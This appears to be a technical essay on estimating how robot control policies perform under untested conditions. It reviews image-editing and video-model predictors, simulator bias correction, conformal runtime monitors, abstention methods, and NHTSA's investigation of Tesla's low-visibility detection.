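A bound based on how often an untested condition occurs is the same for a slightly blue lamp as for total darkness. An engineer often also knows at least what the new condition would look like. If a picture of the condition were enough to estimate a policy's performance under it, some robot trials would be unnecessary. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method of this kind developed at Google DeepMind.

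### Predicting success from edited pictures

RoboART needs the policy, its nominal success rate, and pictures from the start of nominal episodes. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, edits each picture to follow a written instruction, such as changing the mat under the objects from pink to blue. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects all four.

RoboART then feeds each edited picture to the policy without moving the robot, and records the vector $\phi(o)$ that the policy computes internally before it chooses a motion. It compares this with the vector of a nominal picture $o'$ by the cosine distance

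$$d(o,o') = 1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o')\rVert}.$$

For example, the cosine distance between the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2. The anomaly score $s(o)$ is the average distance from $o$ to its $k$ nearest nominal pictures. Because the vectors come from the policy itself, a new mat colour can score high for one policy and low for another that ignores colour.

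The next step turns scores into a success rate. Given $n$ held-out nominal pictures and a nominal success rate $R_{\text{nom}}$, RoboART sorts the scores of these pictures and sets the threshold $\tau$ at the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)\,R_{\text{nom}} \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. The share of nominal pictures above the threshold then roughly equals the nominal failure rate. For a changed condition $f$ with a set $S_f$ of edited pictures, the predicted success rate is one minus the share above the same threshold:

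$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f, \qquad \alpha_f = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } S_f \text{ with } s(o) > \tau}{\text{number of pictures in } S_f}.$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 65% of nominal episodes and there are 70 held-out pictures. The threshold is the 47th smallest score, say 0.12, and 23 of the 70 pictures (33%) score above it. If 80 of 100 pictures edited to show blue light score above 0.12, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. If 38 of 100 pictures edited to add a person beside the table score above 0.12, the predicted success rate is 62%.

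Setting the threshold this way is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to bound an error rate for new data of the same kind. Here it bounds how often new nominal pictures exceed the threshold. The bound isn't guaranteed to hold for edited pictures, and it doesn't establish that the nominal pictures above the threshold come from the episodes that fail. The threshold is chosen so that the share of pictures above it matches the failure rate in the nominal condition, and only real trials can show whether the two rates still match when the scene changes. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) point out in *RoboMD* that many unfamiliar inputs cause no failure and that policies also fail on familiar ones.

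### How accurate the predictions were

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two policies that had learned to grasp objects on a pink mat from more than 3,000 demonstrations. One was a plain diffusion policy, which produces a motion by gradually removing noise from a random one. The other was a hybrid that used a conventional motion planner for the long approach. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials. The twelve changed conditions were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue mat; one of four distractors; a person close to the table; and a different table height. The test took more than 500 trials on the robot, with at least 20 per condition for each policy.

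| Predictions compared with real success rates | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures: rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited pictures: average error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Edited pictures, with the other policy's settings: rank correlation | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Edited pictures, with the other policy's settings: average error | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Real pictures: rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
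| Real pictures: average error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

RoboART correctly predicted that the new table height would hurt the hybrid policy far more than the person would. In the real trials, success fell to about 10% with the new height and hardly changed with the person. However, the rank correlation of 0.7 is based on only twelve conditions, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Majumdar and colleagues describe both average errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is fair for the hybrid policy, whose average error was 10 points, but generous for the plain policy, whose average error was 19. If the true success rate is 50%, a rate measured over 20 trials misses it by about 9 points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by about that much. If the noise and the prediction errors are independent and roughly normal, the predictions for the plain policy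 were themselves off by about 17 points on average. Estimating the success rate from five or six real trials per condition would have been about as accurate.

The results also depend on two settings, the number of neighbours $k$ and the number of nominal pictures used for comparison. The published results use 5 neighbours and 3,000 pictures for the hybrid policy, and 10 neighbours and 500 pictures for the plain one. Swapping these settings between the policies lowers both rank correlations to just over 0.5. Someone with a new policy and no trials in changed conditions would not know which settings to use.

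The last two rows of the table come from real photographs of the changed scenes, about 20 per condition. They gave larger average errors than the edited pictures for both policies, whereas they should have given smaller ones if unrealistic editing were the main source of error. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the larger errors to having a fifth as many pictures, but that explains only part of the error. If the share of pictures above the threshold truly equalled the failure rate, 20 pictures and 20 outcomes would differ by at most about 13 points on average by chance, and the errors were 20 and 21. For the plain policy, the original threshold also flagged most pictures in the changed conditions, so Majumdar and colleagues loosened it by assuming a nominal success rate of 80% instead of 65%. More of the error seems to come from using unfamiliarity to predict failure than from unrealistic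 editing.

### Collecting data where the prediction is worst

Even a rough ranking can show where new training data would help. RoboART predicted that blue light, the new table height and the blue mat would hurt the hybrid policy most. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions, which took about an hour per condition, and trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new. Its success rate rose to between two and seven times its former level in these three conditions, and to between two and five times under the other light and mat colours, for which they had collected no data.

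These multiples are partly due to the low starting rates, since a policy at 10% has room to improve sevenfold, unlike one at 65%. The gains in conditions without new data carried over from blue light and a blue mat to other colours of light and mat. This transfer was within a class of change, so it is consistent with the finding that OFT-Plus gained nothing in classes outside its extra training. The experiment also had no comparison policy trained on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right conditions.

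### Running the policy inside a video model

RoboART evaluates an episode from its first picture. A video model (a world model that outputs camera pictures) can generate the rest of the episode, with the policy choosing its motions from the generated pictures. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 on robot recordings to do this. To create a changed condition, they edited the first picture from the overhead camera and used another version of Veo to generate the three other camera views. People then judged whether each 8-second generated episode showed success.

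Unusually, the researchers also tested the video model's predictions in changed conditions, by rebuilding the edited scenes with real objects. The whole study took more than 1,600 real trials. For the policy that did best in nominal scenes, the model predicted that small and large soft toys would reduce performance the least, a coloured cloth on the table more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Results from the real trials largely matched this ranking. To score the ranking, the study takes each change and finds the largest gap in real success between it and any change ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. The score was 0.06, where 0 is a perfect ranking.

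The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only four changes. Even with the nominal setting as a fifth point, it would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. The predicted rates were all lower than the real ones, so they can be used to tell which change is worse, but not to estimate the actual success rate. None of the four changes involved lighting or a moved camera.

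Papers on newer video models report higher correlations, but these come mostly from comparing policies or tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares 18 policies, using 20 real and 50 generated episodes for each. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pools results across three policies and four tasks. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares five policies on each of 20 tasks, with a conventional simulator as the reference.

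| Study | What varied between the points | Correlation with reference success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Four changes of scene, one policy | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | 18 policies | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, *ProWorld* | Three policies and four tasks, pooled | 0.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *WorldFailBench* | Five policies within each task, best of seven video models | 0.60 |

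Pooling tasks makes a high correlation easier to reach, because a video model gets credit for reproducing differences in difficulty between tasks. WorldFailBench calculates the correlation within each task and then averages. Noise doesn't explain its low correlation, since rerunning the reference simulator gave 0.94. The studies also use different models and robots, so pooling is unlikely to fully explain why their correlations differ.

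A common fault in generated episodes is showing a success that never happened. For example, the gripper misses a cup, but the next frames show the cup rising with it. This violates what *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls outcome preservation, the requirement that a generated episode end in the same success or failure as the real one. Realistic images alone don't ensure outcome preservation. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 324,000 generated segments and found that following the robot's motions faithfully over a long episode mattered more than short-term visual realism.

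Training on recordings of failures helps prediction, because demonstrations mostly show success. Wang and colleagues added simulated failures to ProWorld's training data. According to their fitted lines, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would score about 34% if ProWorld were trained without the failure data and 27% if trained with it.

The direction of the error varies too. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which covers two visual settings in a simulator, 26 of the 109 successes generated by an earlier video model, Ctrl-World, were really failures. *Physical AI* reports that the same model underestimated success on real robots. An engineer therefore can't measure the error once and subtract it everywhere. *DreamTrue* also gave each video model the complete sequence of motions from an episode that the policy had already run. Predicting the result of known motions is easier than predicting an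 episode that nobody has run.

### Sharp drops that video models miss

Predicting the point at which a small change in the scene makes a policy fail is the hardest case, and WorldFailBench tests it directly. Zhang and colleagues gradually changed the position, orientation or size of an object in the RoboTwin simulator until they found neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. They selected 60 such pairs, remeasured the reference rates with new random seeds, and ran the same policies inside seven video models.

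In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the video model understated the size of the difference. The best model for each kind of change got the direction right in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

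These pairs were deliberately chosen to be difficult. A model that placed the point of failure 20 degrees too far along would miss the whole drop, even if its predictions were good at most other angles. The robot also has to move differently to grasp a turned bottle, so the test gives no direct evidence about changes to lamps or tablecloths. It does show that a video model can overestimate a policy's robustness where a tester most needs a warning.

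### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator is biased, one remedy is to measure the bias. SureSim, a method by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combines $n$ real trials, each paired with a simulated copy, with $N$ further simulated trials. In its simplest form, if $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ the score of its simulated copy, the estimate of average real performance is

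$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose 700 simulated trials average 0.62. In 60 paired trials, the simulator averages 0.65 and the robot 0.55. The simulator's average is 0.10 too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52.

The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes it imprecise. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their differences have variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. When $\rho$ is below 0.5, the estimate is less precise than the average of the real trials alone.

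Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy on about 120 objects after it had learned to pick up only a tomato. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by over 25%. For a version of π0 tested with four initial object positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. Most of the simulator's predictive value evidently came from reproducing the difficulty of that position.

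SureSim cannot predict success in a condition without real trials. The real trials must be a random sample of the situations of interest, so if those include dim rooms, some trials have to take place there. It also estimates only the average success rate across those situations, not a rate for each condition. The tests on the real robot varied objects and starting positions, not light, background or viewpoint. The experimenters adjusted the simulated lighting to make the policy succeed as often as possible, which is reasonable for their purpose but would make the simulator a poor guide to the effects of light.

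### Searching for failures automatically

RoboMD starts from labelled successes and failures of a policy under various changes, such as new table colours and lighting. A network learns an embedding space where episodes with the same outcome are close together and those with different outcomes are far apart. Reinforcement learning then trains a second policy to move through this space towards failures. No robot or simulator runs during the search, because RoboMD takes the outcome at each point from the nearest labelled episode. RoboMD then ranks changes by how likely they are to cause failure, including some that are not in the labelled data.

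Given one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked them correctly 76% to 84% of the time on three simulated tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. On 21 unseen variations in simulation, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task. With so few variations, 61% is compatible with guessing if about half of them cause failure. On a real arm, it correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, including one it had not seen before.

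As with RoboART, the ranking was useful for choosing training data. Sagar and colleagues raised a simulated policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8% by training it further on the failures that RoboMD selected, compared with 85.5% when they used all known failures and about seven times as much data. The validation covers changed appearances, but RoboMD first needs failures under related changes. If a red table has caused failures, RoboMD can suggest that a black one will be a problem, but it has much less evidence about a kind of change that nobody has tried.

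### What the predictors cannot see

RoboART's edits have the usual faults of altered images. Lighting edits leave the shadows unchanged, and an added object can have different shapes in the overhead and wrist camera views. The instructions for adding distractors also barred the editing model from hiding any objects on the mat, whereas the real distractors partly hid some.

RoboART cannot account for changes that are not visible in the first image, such as a bottle being full instead of empty or a lamp failing halfway through the task. A video model can generate the rest of the episode, but it must still estimate the bottle's weight from its appearance.

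Neither the RoboART tests nor the Veo study included a moved camera, which is a more serious gap because moving the camera causes the largest losses in most current policies. Editing a picture to show a new viewpoint requires inventing surfaces that the original camera did not see. An anomaly score may also miss the problem. Turning a scene camera by 2 degrees produces a picture much like the nominal one, and the policy's internal vector may barely change, but a policy that relied on image position alone would already reach too far to one side.

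In that case the predictor fails for the same reason as the policy, because it relies on the policy's representation. Video models have a separate representation, but scenes or motions can also differ from their training data. *Physical AI* adds that a new version of a policy may lead to situations outside the range in which testers validated the video model, so they have to validate it again even if the model hasn't changed.

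### When a prediction can replace a trial

Whether a prediction is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose an engineer will use the plain diffusion policy only where it succeeds at least half the time. An average prediction error of 17 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 50%, the engineer would need a prediction of about 85%, which is out of reach for a policy that succeeds in 65% of nominal episodes. But a prediction of 10% would put the true rate below about 45% with the same confidence. The engineer can therefore reject some conditions without a trial, but would need trials to approve any.

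The same calculation would allow the hybrid policy to be approved at a predicted rate of a little over 60%. That threshold relies on twelve conditions and on settings that happened to suit this policy. A prediction can reasonably replace a trial when someone has compared predictions with real outcomes for the same policy and the same class of change, when the predicted rate is far from the pass mark, and when a mistake would do little harm. These requirements rule out relying on prediction for an untested class of change, and usually for a robot working near people.

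In other cases a prediction can only help choose which trials to run. Choromanski and colleagues used the video model Veo for this, looking for unsafe behaviour. In one generated episode, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved as predicted. A failure confirmed on the real robot is conclusive even if the video model is unreliable, but a generated success still needs checking.

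Running trials only in conditions with low predicted performance would never reveal a condition that is wrongly predicted to be safe. With 100 trials, an engineer might run 60 in the conditions with the lowest predictions and draw the other 40 at random from the expected mix of conditions. The random trials measure how far the predictions can be trusted. The engineer can also use them to correct the predicted average with SureSim's formula, which works for any score between 0 and 1, including one from RoboART.

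## What can a planner do when it meets an untested condition in operation?

A robot that has passed every test may still meet an untested condition at work, such as new lamps. It is then too late to run trials or generate video, so the system has to recognise the problem and respond during the task. The usual design adds a monitor, a program that checks the planner's inputs or internal signals and can interrupt the planner.

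The monitor first has to detect that something is unfamiliar, for which it can use the kind of anomaly score that RoboART calculates before deployment, applied to live images instead of edited ones. It then has to determine whether the difference matters for the task, which a measure of unfamiliarity alone can't show. A score trained to predict failure would be more useful, but training it requires examples of failures, and none are available for an untested condition.

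The best response depends on the cause and the time available. Slowing down reduces motion blur but doesn't correct the view from a displaced camera. A person can tell the robot which of two cups to pick up, if the answer arrives in time. Switching to a simpler controller works if that controller relies on something the change hasn't affected, such as the wrist camera after someone has knocked the scene camera. Stopping is usually safe for an arm above an empty table, but it may be the most dangerous option for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Pausing helps only if the change is brief, so it won't help with a broken lamp.

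### What a monitor costs

Suppose a monitor stops 5% of the episodes that would have succeeded and 80% of those that would have failed. The monitor's value depends on how often the planner fails, as these figures for 1,000 episodes show.

| | Planner fails 2% of the time | Planner fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 16 | 240 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 60 |
| Needless stops | 49 | 35 |
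| Share of stops that are needless | 75% | 13% |
| Failure rate among episodes that continue | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Episodes completed successfully | 931 | 665 |

For a planner that fails in 2% of episodes, three out of four stops are needless, and an operator may soon ignore the alarm or switch it off. For one that fails in 30%, most stops are justified, but 8.3% of the episodes that continue still fail, about four times the failure rate of the better planner without a monitor.

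Whether the monitor is worth having also depends on how the loss from a failure, $F$, compares with the loss from a stop, $c$. At the 2% rate, the monitor prevents 16 failures but causes 65 stops, so it is worth having if $16F > 65c$, or if a failure is at least about four times as bad as a stop. At the 30% rate, a failure only has to be about 1.15 times as bad.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful in an untested condition. If new lamps made every picture look odd and the monitor stopped 60% of harmless episodes instead of 5%, the better planner would have 588 needless stops in 1,000 episodes.

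### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction can set the monitor's threshold from calibration data. For example, an engineer could record the highest anomaly score in each of 99 successful episodes and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next successful episode comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. RoboART uses the same rule, with the nominal failure rate in place of 5%.

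This threshold limits needless stops but not missed failures. To limit missed failures, the engineer would have to calibrate on failed episodes. With 99 recorded failures, a threshold at the 20th smallest score would miss at most 20% of new failures of the same kind. A single threshold can meet both limits only if the scores separate failures from successes well.

The assurance no longer holds when conditions differ from those in the calibration data, because the new score is not equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. New lamps might push every score above the threshold, so the robot never finishes a task. A displaced camera might leave the scores low even when the planner fails, so the monitor would miss most failures.

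The planner's own actions can also invalidate the calibration, even in a familiar room. Suppose an engineer records how well a robot detects chairs along its usual routes, then enlarges the detected chairs on its map to allow for errors. The robot now plans different routes around them, so it sees the chairs from angles that are rare in the calibration data. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift and proposes a way to calibrate for it.

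### Calibrating for every position

Their system guides a four-legged robot around chairs. A pretrained network, 3DETR, draws a box around each chair it finds in the data from a depth camera, and the planner treats the boxes as obstacles. To calibrate the boxes, Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square and containing one to five chairs. For each room $i$ they calculated the score

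$$U_i = \max_s q_i(s),$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the smallest enlargement of the boxes that makes them cover every chair visible from position $s$. Because the score uses the worst position, it doesn't depend on the route the planner chooses. In practice they checked a fixed set of 2,000 positions, which the planner also used.

Dixit and colleagues allowed an error in at most 15% of new rooms. The basic conformal rule would set the threshold at the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, since 85% of 401 is just under 341. They also wanted 99% confidence that a threshold calculated from their particular sample of rooms would meet the 15% limit, which raised it to about the 357th smallest score. The resulting enlargement was about 0.75 metres.

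For comparison, they calibrated a second system on errors averaged over positions, which gave an enlargement of only 0.05 metres. They then ran both systems with two planner settings, one of which gave the remaining distance ten times as much weight as the other. A run had a misdetection if the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space at any point.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
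|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The averaged calibration far exceeded the 15% limit with both settings, while the worst-position calibration stayed well below it. Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise from 54% to 64% between the planner's two settings to a larger closed-loop shift, but with 100 runs per setting, as in their main test, a difference that size could be chance. Collisions fell as misdetections rose, so a misdetection often does no harm.

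On a real robot, with 30 chair arrangements new to the system, the averaged calibration led to a misdetection in every trial and a collision in half of them. The worst-position calibration kept the robot safe in 90% of trials. This is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, though the 95% interval for 27 successes out of 30 is 74% to 97%.

This safety measure reduces the space the robot can move through. With an enlargement of 0.73 metres on the real robot, a passage 1.8 metres wide had about 0.4 metres left. The robot recovers some of the lost space as it moves, because it treats a spot as occupied only if it was marked as occupied in every view so far.

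The method never raises an alarm and makes the robot equally cautious in every room. Its assurance covers only rooms like those used for calibration, with obstacles that stay still. Calibration could include sensor errors caused by dim light, but dim light would then no longer be an untested condition.

### Adjusting the margin to a measured change

A fixed margin has to be large enough for bad conditions, so it is larger than necessary in good ones. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, adjust the margin during operation. They assume that the machine can measure a number that summarises the change, such as traffic density or road visibility. They call this number a nuisance parameter.

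Their planner predicts where nearby vehicles will go and keeps clear of a region around each prediction. The size of the region depends on how wrong the predictions tend to be. During operation, the system measures the nuisance parameter $\eta$, and a generative model produces synthetic prediction errors typical of that value. The conformal rule turns these into a threshold $C(\eta)$. Because the generated errors may differ from real ones, the system adds a further margin:

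$$C_{\text{robust}} = C(\eta) + \Delta(r),$$

where $r$ is a limit on how far the two distributions of errors can differ. If $r$ is correct, and the planner can find a plan that avoids every region at each step, the chance of a collision stays below the chosen limit.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and a target of 90% safety. They used ten settings that differed in how far the obstacles drifted sideways, and trained the generative model on every second one. When the car planned once and never corrected its course, a threshold from a single fixed setting led to frequent collisions. Synthetic data without the extra margin also led to some collisions, but with the margin, safety was nearly perfect in all ten settings. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for all versions, even where the predicted regions were too small.

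The nuisance parameter was the obstacles' sideways speed, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works in fog or darkness. To use it in those conditions, an engineer would need a reliable measure of visibility and recordings at many levels of visibility. Of the five settings left out of training, four lay between training settings and one just beyond the mildest, so the tests also give little evidence about conditions far outside the recorded range. In a severe condition, the regions might grow until no safe plan exists, so the car would still need a fallback.

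### Declining to act

Some systems have a VLA propose several actions and then carry out the one that scores best, which doesn't help if all of them are bad. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of carrying out none. In its main tests, OpenVLA-OFT produces eight candidates by adding random noise to its original output. A small network then estimates the risk that the selected candidate will press too hard on something, and the robot abstains if the estimated risk exceeds a conformal threshold.

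Singh and colleagues set a separate force limit for each task, slightly above the forces that experts normally used, because a single limit of 50 newtons would have counted 92% of expert demonstrations with a packet of butter as unsafe.

On a variant of LIBERO's Object suite, 8.6% of actions were unsafe without abstention. With BOKBO, the robot carried out 80% of its decisions, and 3.1% of those were unsafe. An ordinary threshold tuned on held-out data did almost as well, at 3.4%, but BOKBO's conformal threshold was more consistent. Over repeated random splits of the data, its unsafe rate mostly stayed between 1.8% and 6.1%, compared with 2.0% to 14.3% for the ordinary threshold.

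Singh and colleagues say that their method limits unsafe actions to 5% of those carried out. But their formula limits unsafe actions carried out to 5% of all decisions, including decisions the robot does not carry out. If the robot carries out 80% of its decisions, 5% of all decisions is 6.25% of those carried out. The next table therefore includes how often the measured rate met the stricter target of 5% of actions carried out.

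| Test condition | Median unsafe rate among actions carried out | Data divisions that met the 5% target | Median share of decisions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects not used in calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different task suite | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More action noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

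The paper's abstract reports that the bound held under four shifts, but the detailed results show three. The bound failed under extra noise, where the robot carried out 84% of its decisions, up from 78%, even though its actions had become more dangerous. A monitor outside its calibrated range can therefore become less cautious as the danger increases.

BOKBO's tests also show that wide disagreement among a policy's candidate actions, a popular signal of uncertainty, can be misleading. When the candidates were generated by adding noise, their disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with unsafe actions. Candidates drawn from the policy's own range of likely actions gave a more informative signal, though still a weaker one than the trained network.

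All these tests took place in simulation, and none changed the lighting, background or camera. The risk network uses image features from both cameras, so a visual change would alter its input and could make its estimates too high or too low. The network is also specific to one policy. When Singh and colleagues applied a network trained for OpenVLA-OFT to π0-FAST, only 42% of data divisions met the target.

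### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone to detect the road, and its fallback is the driver. A separate degradation detection system is supposed to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating the detection system in October 2024.

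NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

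In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this stage often precedes a recall. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests.

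In several requests, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and hand over control. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres every second, so during three delays of two seconds each it travels 180 metres, which is farther than a driver can see in thick fog. The driver then still has to react, and according to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene.

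In the letter, NHTSA also raises the trade-off between missed failures and needless alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether anyone studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. It also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether this made the system miss more cases of poor visibility. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

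The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail, but estimating how often it fails would also require the number of drives in glare, fog or dust in which it worked correctly. NHTSA has asked for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the system correctly gave no alarm, for two versions of the detection system. It has also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test each version.

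### Scoring a monitor

Counts like these are most useful when testers separate them by class of change. The next table shows invented results for a monitor over 200 episodes in each class.

| Class of change | Failures missed | Harmless episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1 of 10 (10%) | 76 of 190 (40%) |
| Background | 1 of 10 (10%) | 57 of 190 (30%) |
| Viewpoint | 58 of 100 (58%) | 11 of 100 (11%) |
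| All classes | 60 of 120 (50%) | 144 of 480 (30%) |

The monitor raises too many false alarms for harmless changes of light and background, and it misses most failures caused by a moved camera. The bottom row doesn't show this difference, and a single accuracy figure, here 66%, would show even less. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the viewpoint failures, but the robot would then stop even more often under new lamps.

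To tell whether a stop was needless, a tester has to know what would have happened without it. In simulation or a safe laboratory, the monitor can record its alarms without interrupting the planner, so every episode runs to its end. An alarm should count as a caught failure only if it comes early enough for the fallback to work, so a warning just before impact counts as a miss.

A good planner fails so rarely that its rate of missed failures is hard to measure. In the table, one of the ten failures under lighting changes was missed, which gives a 95% interval of 2% to 40% for the miss rate. Harsher conditions would produce more failures, but these may be easier to detect than failures under mild changes.

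The fallback needs to be tested too. If a robot hands over to a simpler controller that then drops the cup, the monitor has detected the problem but the task has still failed. Testers should therefore also report how episodes ended after each alarm and how long a person took to respond.

Testers can imitate an untested condition by leaving out one class of change when they prepare the monitor, as they can when they train a planner. For example, they could train the monitor and set its threshold with changes of only lighting and background, then move the camera and measure the monitor's errors.
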